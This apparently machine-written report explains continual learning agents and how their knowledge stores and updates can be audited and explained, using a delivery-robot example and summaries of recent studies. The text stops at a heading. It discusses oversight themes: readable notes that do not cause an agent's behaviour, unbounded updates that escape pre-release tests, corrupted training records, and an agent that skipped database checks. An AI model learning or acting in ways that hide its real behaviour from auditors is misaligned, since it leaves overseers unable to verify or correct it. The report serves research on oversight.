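# Auditing and explaining continually learning agents through readable knowledge stores

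## How continually learning agents work and what they store

A continually learning agent is a computer system that acts in an environment and whose behaviour keeps changing after its release, through lasting updates from its own experience. It could be a household robot that adapts to one family's kitchen, or a coding assistant that keeps notes on the software project it works in. By contrast, most machine-learning systems stay fixed once their developers have trained and tested them. Research on agents that keep learning comes mainly from reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, and more recently from work on agents that run on large language models.

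### Learning by trial and error

A hypothetical delivery robot works in an office block, then in a clinic, then in a library, and has to learn each building in turn. Its *state* at any moment consists of its position, its sensor readings and the parcel on board. It takes an *action*, such as driving forward, waiting or pushing a door, which leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. For example, the robot might lose 1 point for each move and gain 10 for a completed delivery. Its *policy* is the rule or function it uses to choose an action in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that earns the robot as much reward as possible over time.

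The *value* of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from then on if it follows a given policy. This is written V = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)], where R is the reward for taking action a in state s, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. For a delivery that ends after a few minutes, γ can be 1. Suppose the robot is at a junction. The corridor always takes 4 moves, so it is worth 10 − 4 = 6. The lift takes 2 moves when it is free and 8 when it is busy, and it is busy half the time, so it takes 5 moves on average and is worth 10 − 5 = 5. A good policy therefore takes the corridor. The robot doesn't know these values at the start, so it tries both routes many times and shifts its estimates towards the rewards it received.

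An agent in a very small building could keep a table with one estimate for every state. A robot with a camera meets too many states for a table, so developers use a neural network instead. The network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn a state into a choice of action or an estimate of value, and the agent learns by adjusting those weights.

### The update step

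Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the building stays the same. Continual reinforcement learning drops that assumption: rewards may change, or the way the world responds to actions, or both. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, write the general step as

⟨hₖ₋₁, Uₖ₋₁, Dₖ⟩ → ⟨hₖ, Uₖ⟩

Here h is the model, U is any further knowledge the agent carries along, D is new data, and k counts the tasks. When the robot moves from office to clinic, h₁ is the network it trained in the office, U₁ is whatever else it kept, and D₂ is its experience in the clinic. The update produces a new network and new carried-over knowledge. The office data, D₁, do not appear on the left-hand side, so they are lost except for any that the robot stored in U₁.

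Together, h and U make up the agent's *knowledge store*, meaning whatever carries its learning from one task to the next. An *update* is one lasting change to that store. Counting by tasks suits laboratory experiments, where researchers know when one task ends and another begins, but a robot at work may get no signal that its task has changed. Pan and colleagues call it task-agnostic learning when an agent trains without full knowledge of which task it is on, and they consider this setting particularly relevant to real applications.

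### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

In the office, double doors swing open when the robot pushes them. The clinic has motorised double doors that open by themselves after a few seconds and jam if anything pushes them. Training in the clinic therefore adjusts the network's weights to make the robot more likely to wait. But the robot's pushing depended on the same weights, and the new data contain no office doors that would preserve that behaviour. Back in the office, the robot stops in front of a swing door and waits.

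This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new badly damages something old. According to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, research in 1989 showed that successive updates to shared weights could overwrite earlier knowledge. Freezing the weights would prevent this, but the robot would then never learn the clinic. Researchers call the ability to keep old skills *stability* and the ability to acquire new ones *plasticity*, and increasing one tends to reduce the other.

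One well-known method, elastic weight consolidation, makes the conflict easy to see. While the robot trains in the clinic, the method adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of office training, θᵢ is its value now, and Fᵢ estimates how much the office skills depend on that weight. The developer sets λ. At zero the robot learns the clinic freely and forgets the office doors. At a very high setting the important weights hardly move, and if the clinic needs those same weights to take other values, the robot goes on jamming its doors. The method lets a developer choose a point between the two failures. It doesn't abolish the choice.

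With unlimited memory, the robot could mostly avoid this problem by keeping every recording and a separate network for each building. Pan and colleagues reject this as contrary to the purpose of continual learning, and add *scalability*, the ability to learn many tasks on limited resources, as a third requirement. Separate networks would also keep the robot from using what it learned in one building in the next. Much of what it learned in the office, such as steering around people, should speed up its first week in the clinic. Some of what it learned, such as the habit of pushing doors, will do harm there, which is called *negative transfer*.

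### Four kinds of stored knowledge

Pan and colleagues sort the field's methods by what the agent stores or transfers: policy, experience, dynamics or reward. Many methods combine several of these.

A robot can store policies, which are its ways of acting. It could save a complete network for each building and load the right one at the entrance. Progressive neural networks, an early example, add a new column of weights for every task and connect it to the old columns. This protects everything learned before, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. Smaller designs share most of one network and give each building its own output layer, or train a single new network to imitate the old ones. Policy methods are the most common group in the survey, which is unsurprising because the policy directly determines what the agent does.

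The robot can store its experience as recordings in an *experience buffer*. One entry might record that the robot faced a closed swing door, pushed it, saw it open and scored minus 1 point. During clinic training, the robot mixes old office entries with the new ones, so the office doors continue to influence its weights. Buffers take up a lot of memory, and a clinic would have reason to worry about months of camera footage of its patients. Some methods therefore train a second network to generate imitation episodes on demand. This saves space, but the imitations can drift from what really happened and destabilise later learning.

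*Dynamics* are how the world responds to actions, written T(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For example, the robot needs an extra half metre to stop on the library's polished stone floor. If it stores this as a prediction, it can plan a safe approach to the lending desk before it moves. Several methods keep multiple dynamics models and infer which one a new observation belongs to. One rule for this, the Chinese restaurant process, gives each model a starting probability proportional to the number of observations already assigned to it, and reserves a small share for a new model. With 90 observations under "carpet", 9 under "polished floor" and a novelty setting of 1, the starting probabilities are 90% for carpet, 9% for polished floor and 1% for a new model. The method then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each model predicts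 the actual skid.

The last kind is knowledge about reward. The delivery bonus arrives only at the end of a trip, so a robot new to the library gets little useful feedback for a long time. It could bring a *shaping function*, which gives extra reward for steps that often occurred in successful deliveries elsewhere, such as heading for the lift while carrying a parcel. Other methods derive the extra reward from statements in formal logic about the order in which things should happen, or reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar places.

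This classification describes what a store contains, not whether a person can read it. The library's stopping distance might be encoded in thousands of weights or written in one line of a table of floors and distances. The door policy might be a network or a written rule. A *readable store* is a knowledge store whose entries a competent person can understand and check without special decoding. In principle, any of the four kinds of knowledge could be stored this way.

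### Two routes for language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. An agent based on one adds a *harness*, software that assembles the text the model reads, carries out the model's actions and saves material between tasks. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the policy of such an agent as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the model's weights and c is the context, the text the model reads. Behaviour depends on both, so experience can change later behaviour through either. The formula in *Continual Learning Exam* closely resembles the survey's update step: (θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) → (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁), where e is experience and s is everything the agent retains outside its weights. If the developer freezes the weights, all learning must happen in s.

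Companies already use continual learning that updates a model's weights. *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its released coding model on real users' responses, producing a new version every five hours. Cursor says it does this because users are hard to simulate, even though computers are fairly easy to simulate.

On the text route, the agent saves a transcript or a written lesson, and the harness places it in the context of a later task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent that stored verdicts on its work and the corrections it received afterwards. Using Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed collection of documents. Some products offer both routes. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (November 2026) describes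 a tool, then in preview, that uses records of an agent's work to propose changes to its instructions, skills and underlying model.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared the routes directly. They gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, streams of related tasks in four environments, including a software repository and a database, and scored each task before the agent could learn from it. Without any learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Putting transcripts of earlier attempts in its context raised this to 49.4%. Weight updates alone, using a method that makes better-than-average attempts more probable, raised it to 37.0%, and the best combination of the two reached 51.6%. With transcripts, however, the agent in the database environment increasingly submitted answers without running any queries first. Adding weight updates restored much of that checking. The streams were short, at 21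 to 44 tasks. In the longest one, weight updates alone did about as well as transcripts alone, so the advantage of transcripts may not hold over thousands of tasks.

Knowledge stored as text can also be forgotten. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) had a model learn tool use, then finance, then biology. One method, which rewrites the model's standing instructions at each stage, gained almost 40% in finance and then lost nearly all of it during the biology stage. This is compatible with the good result for transcripts, which came from tasks that shared one environment, where old material stays relevant. The same study calls the opposite failure, in which a model doesn't revise an outdated fact, "catastrophic memorizing". The delivery robot would show it by waiting for the clinic's doors to open after the clinic had removed the motors.

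A separate memory that only grows can also lead to forgetting. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "functional forgetting" for when an entry still exists but ranks so low in search results that the agent no longer finds it. The paper also describes agents that save the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while reading. These are stored outside the weights, but people can hardly inspect or edit them, so moving knowledge out of the weights is not enough to make it readable.

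Developers still have practical reasons to prefer text. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes memory in weights as quick to consult but opaque to audit, and outside memory as needing more resources per query but open to inspection and, in principle, reversible. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most deployed agents use inspectable stores for reasons like these, and points to the difficulty of locating a fact such as a user's birthday in the weights. In the wider research field, weights are still the standard place to store what is learned, though *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes learning as spreading increasingly into stores that people can edit. How much agents learn this way is less certain. On the *Continual Learning Exam*, which sets chains of five professional assignments and keeps all weights frozen, the best system passed 47.7% of the levels. Failing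 a level locks the later ones, so the score reflects the difficulty of the work as well as any failure to learn.

### The case for readable knowledge

In a brief note on future work, Pan and colleagues observe that "black-box knowledge is more accessible and predominant than interpretable and well-articulated knowledge". They write that readable knowledge helps people evaluate and explain continual learning, can help transfer knowledge across tasks, and may reduce catastrophic decisions in high-stakes settings such as autonomous driving.

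For the robot, this would mean that an inspector could check its door rules before it returned to the office, and a technician could trace a jammed door to the update that caused it. The library could adopt only the rules that apply there, and somebody might notice a dangerous rule before the robot acted on it. These four benefits are plausible, but the note neither tests them nor cites a study for any of them. A system could also have some of the benefits without the others. A list of rules can be easy to inspect but useless in the next building, and a robot can keep a clear list while something else determines its behaviour. The following sections examine the evidence for each benefit.

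## What it means to audit or explain a learning agent

Suppose the delivery robot jams a ward door by pushing it, after waiting properly at the same door all the previous week. The technician wants to know why it pushed. The clinic's manager wants to know what has changed since last week. The insurer trusts neither of them and wants evidence it can check itself. These requests require different things, so a readable knowledge store may meet one and fail the others, even though people might call an agent "transparent" for satisfying any one of them.

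### Explaining a decision and explaining an update

An agent is *interpretable* if a person can understand how it chooses actions by examining the mechanism that chooses them. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a small decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that a reader can understand as a whole. A robot that follows six door rules is interpretable in this sense, unlike one that runs on a large neural network.

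An *explanation of a decision* answers a narrower question, such as why the robot pushed the ward door at 10:14. If the robot follows six rules, the answer is the rule that applied. If it runs on a network, someone has to construct an explanation afterwards, for example by training a simple model to imitate the network in similar situations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they try to explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action. Some methods can compare two policies, but the survey has no separate category for explaining how a policy changed.

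A constructed explanation can be convincing and wrong. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation, or a knowledge store, reflects what causes the agent's behaviour, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the danger with a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that doesn't match how the model reached that prediction.

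Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says these proxies may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a practical test in which an observer who has the explanation should predict the model's behaviour in similar cases better than an observer who lacks it. If the explanation for the push is that the door had a handle, the observer will predict no push at a door without one. This test is useful, but an unfaithful explanation could still pass it. For example, if every door with a handle in the clinic is also wooden, and the network responds to the wood, the explanation would predict well until the robot moved to a building with metal doors.

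An *explanation of an update* states what the update changed, which experience caused it and how behaviour differs as a result. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that no explanation of the new version alone can provide this. For example, learning that the robot now pushes because of the handle doesn't tell the technician whether handles already mattered last week. *Delta-Audit* (2025) makes the same point and proposes checking whether the change in a model's reliance on its inputs adds up to the change in its output.

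Ciaperoni and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical chatbot that recommends emergency help in 85% of urgent cases. Further medical training raises this to 90%, and a prompt to reason step by step then lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the fall counts as a shift that needs explaining. The explanation has to draw on the chatbot's behaviour before and after the shift and on the intervention in between. It also needs a placebo control, such as a comparable update without the suspected cause, because the behaviour might have changed anyway.

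### What makes an agent auditable

*Auditability* is the degree to which an outsider can use checkable evidence to establish specified facts about an agent and its changes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it similarly, as requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes auditability, a property of a system, from *auditing*, the process of examining the system, and from *accountability*, the goal of determining whether the system broke a rule and who was responsible.

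According to Nian and colleagues, an auditor needs to know what happened, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. One missing field can make the audit fail. If the robot's log includes every push but not the type of door, an auditor can't tell whether the robot obeyed a ban on pushing motorised doors. Nian and colleagues audit actions such as database queries and approvals. For an agent that keeps learning, the log also has to include the agent's updates.

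*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) applies the idea to single claims. "Our robot is safe" isn't auditable because nothing specifies what evidence would settle it. "A technician approved every change to the door rules in March" can be auditable if the clinic states in advance which approval policy applies, which records count, who writes them and how they determine the verdict. If the approval records are complete, one authenticated change without approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor needs evidence that the records include every change. Without that evidence, the claim is undecidable.

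Digital signatures can show that nobody altered the entries in a log, but not that the log is complete. Zhao and colleagues therefore require a second record that the agent doesn't write. For the robot, this could be the storage server's list of every time the rule file changed.

### Three versions of the robot

One version of the delivery robot has an opaque network and a log of every sensor reading, action and weight update, all of which the insurer can verify. The insurer can establish that the robot pushed the ward door at 10:14, that its weights changed on Sunday night and which recordings it trained on. But nobody can explain why the robot pushed the door. An engineer could run Saturday's weights and Monday's weights on the same hundred doors and find that pushes had risen from 3 to 40. That would measure one effect of the update, but it wouldn't explain why either network makes the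 robot push a door.

Another version of the robot adds door rules in plain English to a page every night, but a separate network chooses its actions and never reads the page. A visitor would probably find this robot the easiest to understand. The entry "wait at motorised doors" is readable and plausible, but it isn't faithful, because deleting it wouldn't change what the robot does. (A later section covers experiments that test language-model agents in this way.) Comparing last week's page with this week's would show accurately how the notes changed, but it wouldn't help explain the jammed door. If the clinic sealed each night's page against tampering, an auditor could prove exactly what the notes contained but still couldn't use them to explain the robot's actions.

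A robot with a million readable rules has the opposite problem. It always acts on the single rule that fits the situation, so its rules are faithful and any one decision is easy to explain. But at ten seconds a rule, eight hours a day, reading them all would take a person 347 working days, and the robot would keep changing them in the meantime. A program could search for any rule that makes the robot push a motorised door, so the clinic can audit claims that someone has thought to state, but it can't rely on a reader to notice a danger nobody asked about. The store still meets the definition of a readable store, which requires only that a competent person can understand its individual entries.

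An agent can also be understandable and explainable without being auditable. Suppose the robot follows six rules on a whiteboard, which staff wipe and rewrite as it learns. Anyone can understand the robot and explain what it is doing now, but after the jam nobody can establish which rules were on the board on Tuesday or why they had changed.

### Readable and bounded updates

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, adds two distinctions about the updates themselves. People can understand a *readable* update ("legible" in the posts), such as a new line in a text file, but not an *inscrutable* one, such as a typical change to a network's weights. A *bounded* update can move the agent only a limited distance from the version that developers tested before release, while *unbounded* updates can move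 it arbitrarily far.

Both distinctions are matters of degree. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the series, acknowledges that some weight updates could be interpretable. Another post, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, divides the readability of a memory into four parts: whether it is in natural language, whether people can see how the agent retrieves it, whether they can detach it from the model, and whether the agent reasons openly about it when using it. The notes that the robot ignored are in natural language, but the robot does not reason openly about them.

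A readable update can still cause a large change in behaviour. If the robot obeys its notes, the new line "push every door" takes a second to read but changes what the robot does throughout the building. A developer could also limit the effect of updates that nobody can read, by using a method that keeps the network's probability of pushing within five percentage points of the tested version's on a fixed set of doors.

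Small learning steps may make learning more stable, but an agent is bounded in the sense of the LessWrong posts only if the limit applies to its total distance from a fixed, tested version. *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (2026) describes a game-playing agent whose training kept the policy change at each step to a KL divergence of 0.0005. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and for a choice between two actions, 0.0005 is about the shift from 50–50 to 51.6–48.4. Around fifty such steps in the same direction would turn an even choice into a near-certainty. The agent trained for roughly 13,000 to 54,000 steps per game character (1.7 to 7.1 billion decisions, at 131,072 per step).

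The posts describe updates that are both inscrutable and unbounded as the most dangerous, because people can neither read what the agent has learned nor rely on the tests it passed before release. They express hope that companies won't release such agents to the public, but also say that this restriction may limit what agents can do. They quote the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that an agent couldn't invent whole new fields of knowledge while keeping everything it had learned in its context. If he is right, competition may push developers towards the updates that are hardest to audit.

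### Six properties tested separately

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested some of these distinctions on agents trained on two small control tasks. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and the state consists of four numbers. In Acrobot, the agent has three possible actions for swinging up a two-jointed arm, and the state consists of six numbers. For each task, Liu trained eight small networks from different random starting points for 300 episodes each.

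To compare the networks, Liu divided the range of each number in the observations into four bins, using fixed cut points from random play. Each combination of bins is a symbol, which gives 4⁴ = 256 symbols for CartPole and 4⁶ = 4,096 for Acrobot. A program then extracted rules from the log of each network's training. It wrote a rule for a symbol if the network had taken the same action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. Liu treated auditability as six properties and tested each separately.

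| Property | What Liu tested | Result on CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Trace integrity | Whether the log is unaltered and every step replays exactly | Passed |
| Lossless coding | Whether a compressed log can be restored exactly | Passed, but the file was 8.4% larger than with ordinary compression |
| Rule coverage | How often a rule exists for the current state | 98.3% of steps, with all eight rule sets merged |
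| Behavioural agreement | How often two networks choose the same action in fresh states | 51.4% |
| Composition quality | How well the merged rules perform as a policy | 206 out of 500 |
| Value-model reliability | Whether learned estimates of future reward are good enough for combining agents | Failed, with a score of 9 out of 500 |

Liu's central result is that networks with overlapping rules can still behave differently. Liu measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules across both. For example, two sets of 100 rules that share 72 score 72/128, or about 0.56, which was also the average over all 28 pairs of CartPole networks. Liu then compared the behaviour of one pair with an overlap of 0.58. Their rule sets assigned the same action to all 77 symbols they had in common. But on 10,000 fresh states, half from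 each network's own episodes, the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected if each chose between the two actions at random.

Liu suggests that the bins may be too coarse, so that two networks can share a rule for a symbol and still differ on most of the states that symbol covers. The networks also behaved very differently in each other's usual states, where one of them chose a single direction 4,994 times out of 5,000.

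Another possible reason is that the rules summarise what the networks did during training, when they were still changing and chose actions partly at random, whereas the comparison tested the finished networks. Liu found that a mismatch of this kind caused most of a failure on Acrobot, where a policy merged from the training-time rules scored −443. Relabelling the same logs with the networks' top-ranked actions raised the score to −142. A continually learning agent could have this problem permanently, because its rules may accurately describe only its past behaviour.

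The merged policy, which Liu calls rule fusion, applies whichever matching rule has the most consistent record. If no rule matches, it uses the average output of the eight networks. On CartPole, it beat the chosen comparator by 42.31 points, with a 95% interval of 23.98 to 61.93. However, Liu had picked that comparator for its score during training, and it was one of the weaker networks in testing. Four of the eight networks reached the maximum score of 500, 294.04 points above rule fusion. Rule fusion also scored well below the networks' average score of 331, and a policy that averaged their outputs without any rules scored 500. Rule fusion is useful to an auditor because it can identify the rule behind each decision and flag states where the rule sets disagree or have no answer, but here it scored less than half of the maximum.

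Liu also tried using the rules to restrict what the networks could do during training. On CartPole, three networks improved and five got worse. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from actions that the rules had forced, and the program did not withdraw a rule in any of the eight runs. Readable rules that restrict an agent's actions can therefore prevent it from collecting the evidence that would correct them.

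This is a single-author study of two toy tasks with eight training runs each, and the behavioural comparison covers only one pair of networks. Liu didn't try other bin sizes, and chose the 70% threshold after a stricter one had failed. The networks stopped learning before the audit, so the study doesn't test updates after release. Liu doesn't claim that the extracted rules are human-readable explanations of the networks. The main result is a counterexample to the assumption that agents with similar rules must behave alike, but it can't show how often the assumption fails in larger systems.

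### What an auditor has to ask

Ciaperoni and colleagues want documentation of a changed model to establish what changed, when, why, and which interventions would reverse the change. An auditor of a continually learning agent can ask these four questions and a fifth, which is what measured effect the change had on behaviour.

*What changed, and when?* A readable store makes this fairly easy to answer, because the auditor can compare two dated versions line by line. A digital fingerprint of the weights proves that they changed but doesn't show how. The comparison has to cover everything that can affect behaviour, including the weights, the notes and the software around the model. An auditor who looked only at the robot's notes, for example, would miss the changes that Sunday night's training made to its weights.

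Explaining an update means identifying what caused it, and the recordings used in the update are only candidates. *RL-IF* (2026) defines the influence of a piece of experience by what would have happened over several rounds of training without it, and separates two effects. The experience changes the weights directly, and the changed weights then alter what the agent does and so what data it collects next. If one door jam makes the robot avoid the lobby, it will gather no evidence that the lobby doors work, so the jam will keep shaping its behaviour. A provenance record, which shows where an item of knowledge came from and what has been built on it, can help trace such chains of effects, but it doesn't measure influence by itself.

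People are poor judges of how an update has affected an agent unless they see the right comparison. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 participants corrected an agent in a simple grid game and then decided whether to accept its updated policy. When the update had made the agent worse overall, participants who saw the old and new policies replay the situation they had corrected chose the better policy 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who saw a situation where the two policies' scores differed most. Yet participants rated the replay of their own situation higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. The game was simple and the participants weren't experts, but the result is a reason not to judge an explanation of an update by how satisfied people are with it.

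The LessWrong posts treat people's control over updates, including the ability to roll one back, as separate from readability. A developer can restore last week's weights without understanding them if someone saved a copy. Deleting a readable rule may undo much less. For example, by the time a technician deletes the rule "push every door", a robot may have recorded a week of pushing doors, and the habit could return if the robot trains on those recordings.

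## Why network weights and experience buffers are hard to inspect

After Sunday night's training, the delivery robot's knowledge store consists of a file of weights and a buffer of recordings. A technician can copy every weight and replay every recording, but neither the file nor the buffer contains the kind of statement the technician is looking for, such as "the robot now waits at swing doors".

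### One weight and two doors

Suppose the robot estimates the value of waiting at a door from a single weight, w. The estimate is w at the clinic's motorised doors and 0.8w at the office's swing doors, which look similar to the camera. When w is 1.0, the estimates are 1.0 and 0.8. The robot estimates the value of pushing an office door at 1.0, so it pushes office doors instead of waiting.

In the clinic, waiting turns out to be worth 1.5. The robot corrects its weight after each visit:

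w ← w + α × (observed value − estimate) × x

Here α is the step size, and x is how strongly the estimate depends on w, which is 1 in the clinic and 0.8 in the office. With α at 0.5, the first visit to the clinic raises w to 1.25, the second raises it to 1.375, and later visits bring it very close to 1.5. This raises the estimate for the office from 0.8 to 1.2, although the robot hasn't been there for weeks. After only two clinic visits, the office estimate is 0.8 × 1.375 = 1.1, which is enough to make waiting there look better than pushing. When the robot returns to the office, it will therefore wait in front of a swing door instead of pushing it.

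Researchers call this *interference* between states. Learning about one situation changes behaviour in another because both depend on the same weights. The harmful form is catastrophic forgetting, and the useful form is generalisation. If state 2 were the library's motorised doors, the same rise from 0.8 to 1.2 would save the robot from learning about them separately. The log entry "w: 1.0 → 1.5" would be accurate in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. To interpret it, an auditor would need to know every state that w affects and how close the alternatives were in each.

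More weights let a network fit both doors, but they make each weight harder to interpret. Suppose the estimate is the product of two weights, u × w. Then u = 1 and w = 1.5 give the same behaviour as u = 3 and w = 0.5, so training could triple u and cut w by two thirds without changing anything the robot does. An auditor therefore can't interpret a change in one weight without knowing how the others changed, and there are many others. Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, trained simulated walking robots whose policies each consisted of 20 small networks with two layers of 128 units. The connections between those two layers alone have 20 × 128 × 128 = 327,680 weights.

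### How much a weight matters

Elastic weight consolidation, the method that penalises changes to important weights, might seem to give the auditor a map of the network. For one weight the penalty is

(λ/2) × F × (w − w*)²

In the two-door example, w*, the value after office training, is 1.0. F, the weight's importance to the office skills, is the squared sensitivity of the office estimate to w, or 0.8² = 0.64. If the developer sets λ to 2, moving w to 1.5 adds a penalty of 1 × 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16.

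Clinic training now minimises this penalty plus its own error, which is half the square of the gap between w and 1.5. The total is lowest when w is about 1.22, which makes the office estimate 0.98. That is just below the value of pushing, so the robot still pushes office doors. With λ at 1, w settles at about 1.30 and the office estimate is 1.04, so the robot waits.

So F helps protect the office behaviour but does not describe it. Because F is a square, a weight that raises the value of waiting by 0.8 and a weight that lowers it by 0.8 have the same importance. F can also be an average over a hundred different situations, with no record of which ones contributed. The method also scores each weight separately, so if u triples while w falls by two thirds, it penalizes both changes even though the behaviour is the same.

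An auditor could still use the penalty as an alarm, retesting the old skills whenever an update moves many important weights a long way. The alarm wouldn't indicate which skills to test, and once the office data are gone, nobody can check F by recalculating it.

### What an experience buffer leaves out

The recordings in an experience buffer are much easier to understand than network weights. Anyone can watch the robot push the ward door at 10:14 and see the door jam. But the recordings are poor evidence of what the agent learned.

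Network weights and experience buffers are hard to inspect partly because training mixes the records together repeatedly. In the experiments by Hiraoka and colleagues, the agent made four updates for each new record and drew 256 stored records for each update, so it used the average record about a thousand times (4 × 256 = 1,024). If an agent draws evenly from everything it has stored so far, it uses old records more than new ones. It would use a record from 1% of the way through training about 4,700 times, and one from the halfway point about 700 times. The buffer doesn't preserve these counts. Even if it did, they wouldn't show how much each record changed the network, because a few uses of a surprising record might change it far more than a thousand uses of one it already predicted well.

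The records also do not show what the network generalised from them. Suppose that every successful wait in the buffer happened at a motorised door in a brightly lit corridor. The robot may have learned to wait at motorised doors or to wait wherever the lights are on. Both lessons fit every recording, so an auditor could watch them all without finding out which lesson the robot will apply at night, when the lights are off.

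Most buffers are also incomplete. In *selective replay*, the agent keeps only some of its experience, such as the most recent, the most surprising or a random sample. If the robot makes 100,000 records a day and has room for a million, a buffer of recent records loses Monday's jam by the end of the following week, although the jam's effect on the weights may remain. With a random sample, each record has a 10% chance of remaining after 100 days. If the buffer keeps the most surprising records, an auditor who counted the jams in it would greatly overestimate how often the robot jams doors. The operator could archive everything the agent discards, but the clinic would then have to store and protect the footage of its patients.

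*Generative replay* replaces stored records with imitations produced by a second network, so a technician who finds an episode of the robot pushing a ward door can't assume it happened. The second network is also a file of weights, and each new version usually learns partly from the previous version's output. If every version reproduced a rare event only 90% as often as its predecessor, the event would appear about 35% as often after ten versions. Labelling synthetic episodes would keep auditors from mistaking them for recordings, but wouldn't restore the originals.

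### Estimating which experiences mattered

Opaque updates may still be explainable. The most direct way to find out whether a record mattered is to delete it, retrain the agent from scratch and compare the results. This is called *leave-one-out* estimation. The computation needed to test every record this way grows with the square of the length of training, because a longer run has more records to test and each test takes longer.

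Hiraoka and colleagues avoid the retraining by preparing the agent in advance. They give each group of 5,000 records a random mask that switches off about half of the agent's 20 small networks whenever it trains on that group. The networks that were off learn little or nothing directly from those records. To estimate the group's influence, the researchers run the agent on those networks alone and measure how its performance changes. For a simulated humanoid, this took about 1.6 days, compared with an estimated 462 days for leave-one-out on the same groups.

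The researchers checked the estimates by testing whether each group of records appeared to improve the agent's results on those same records, as it should. The estimates of value passed this test more than 90% of the time in all four simulated bodies. Those for the policy passed more than 70% of the time in the worst case, where guessing would score 50%. The test checks the direction of an effect, not its size. The researchers also used the method to repair agents. In the two worst of ten runs with a one-legged hopper, switching off the influence of the most harmful group raised the average score from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. Some of the harmful records showed the hopper stumbling or falling.

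In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents 5,000 corrupted records halfway through training, with the rewards reversed and multiplied by 100. The method marked these records as unusually influential on the value estimates in seven of eight tasks. But when the researchers measured influence by how accurately the agent predicted its own reward, the corrupted records appeared helpful, so an auditor who looked only for harmful records on that measure would have missed them.

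The masks also change the agent being examined. Two groups' masks can overlap by half, so removing one group's influence removes some of the other's. Choosing which group to delete took up to 3 million extra steps in the simulator, twice as many as the longest training run, which would be impractical for a clinic whose robot kept jamming doors in the meantime.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) score single records without changing the agent's design. They use proximal policy optimisation, a common training method in which the agent repeatedly collects a new batch of experience and updates its policy on it. For each weight, they multiply the change a record causes by how strongly increasing that weight would make a chosen action more likely. The score is the sum of these products. For example, if a record changes two weights by 0.3 and −0.1, and the weights' effects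 on the likelihood of pushing are 1 and 2, the score is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.1, which means the record made pushing slightly more likely.

This can reveal something about generalisation that the buffer alone can't. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues tracked the records that most strengthened the agent's habit of slowing down behind another car. Early in training, these were records in which slowing down had seemed to go well, whatever the traffic. Later, they were mostly records in which the car was close behind another, so the agent had begun to connect the action with the situation. Once learning levelled off, the scores shrank towards zero and became mostly noise.

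The most harmful records tended to have a wrong *advantage estimate*, the agent's calculation of how much better an action was than its usual behaviour. In one maze, the agent moved away from the goal but estimated that this was better than its usual behaviour. A person watching the recording would not see the mistake, because it was in a number attached to the recording. Filtering out harmful records let agents match the results of ordinary training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, which is good evidence that the scores contain causal information on average. However, each score covers only one round of training, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be clearly interpreted as what would have happened without the record.

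*RL-IF*, the October 2026 successor, estimates influence over several rounds. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some records of the craft steadying itself looked harmful after one round but proved beneficial later. The researchers tested their estimates by removing sets of records, retraining, and comparing the real effects with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relationship, the estimates scored 0.19 for a simulated four-legged robot and 0.22 for a simulated cheetah, while an older type of single-round estimate scored 0.06 and 0.14. Filtering records with the new estimates cut the experience needed to match ordinary training by 42.8% on average. A correlation of about 0.2 is therefore useful for discarding records in bulk, but it is far too weak to support telling an insurer that one particular recording caused the robot to jam the ward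 door.

### Explaining a decision by past cases

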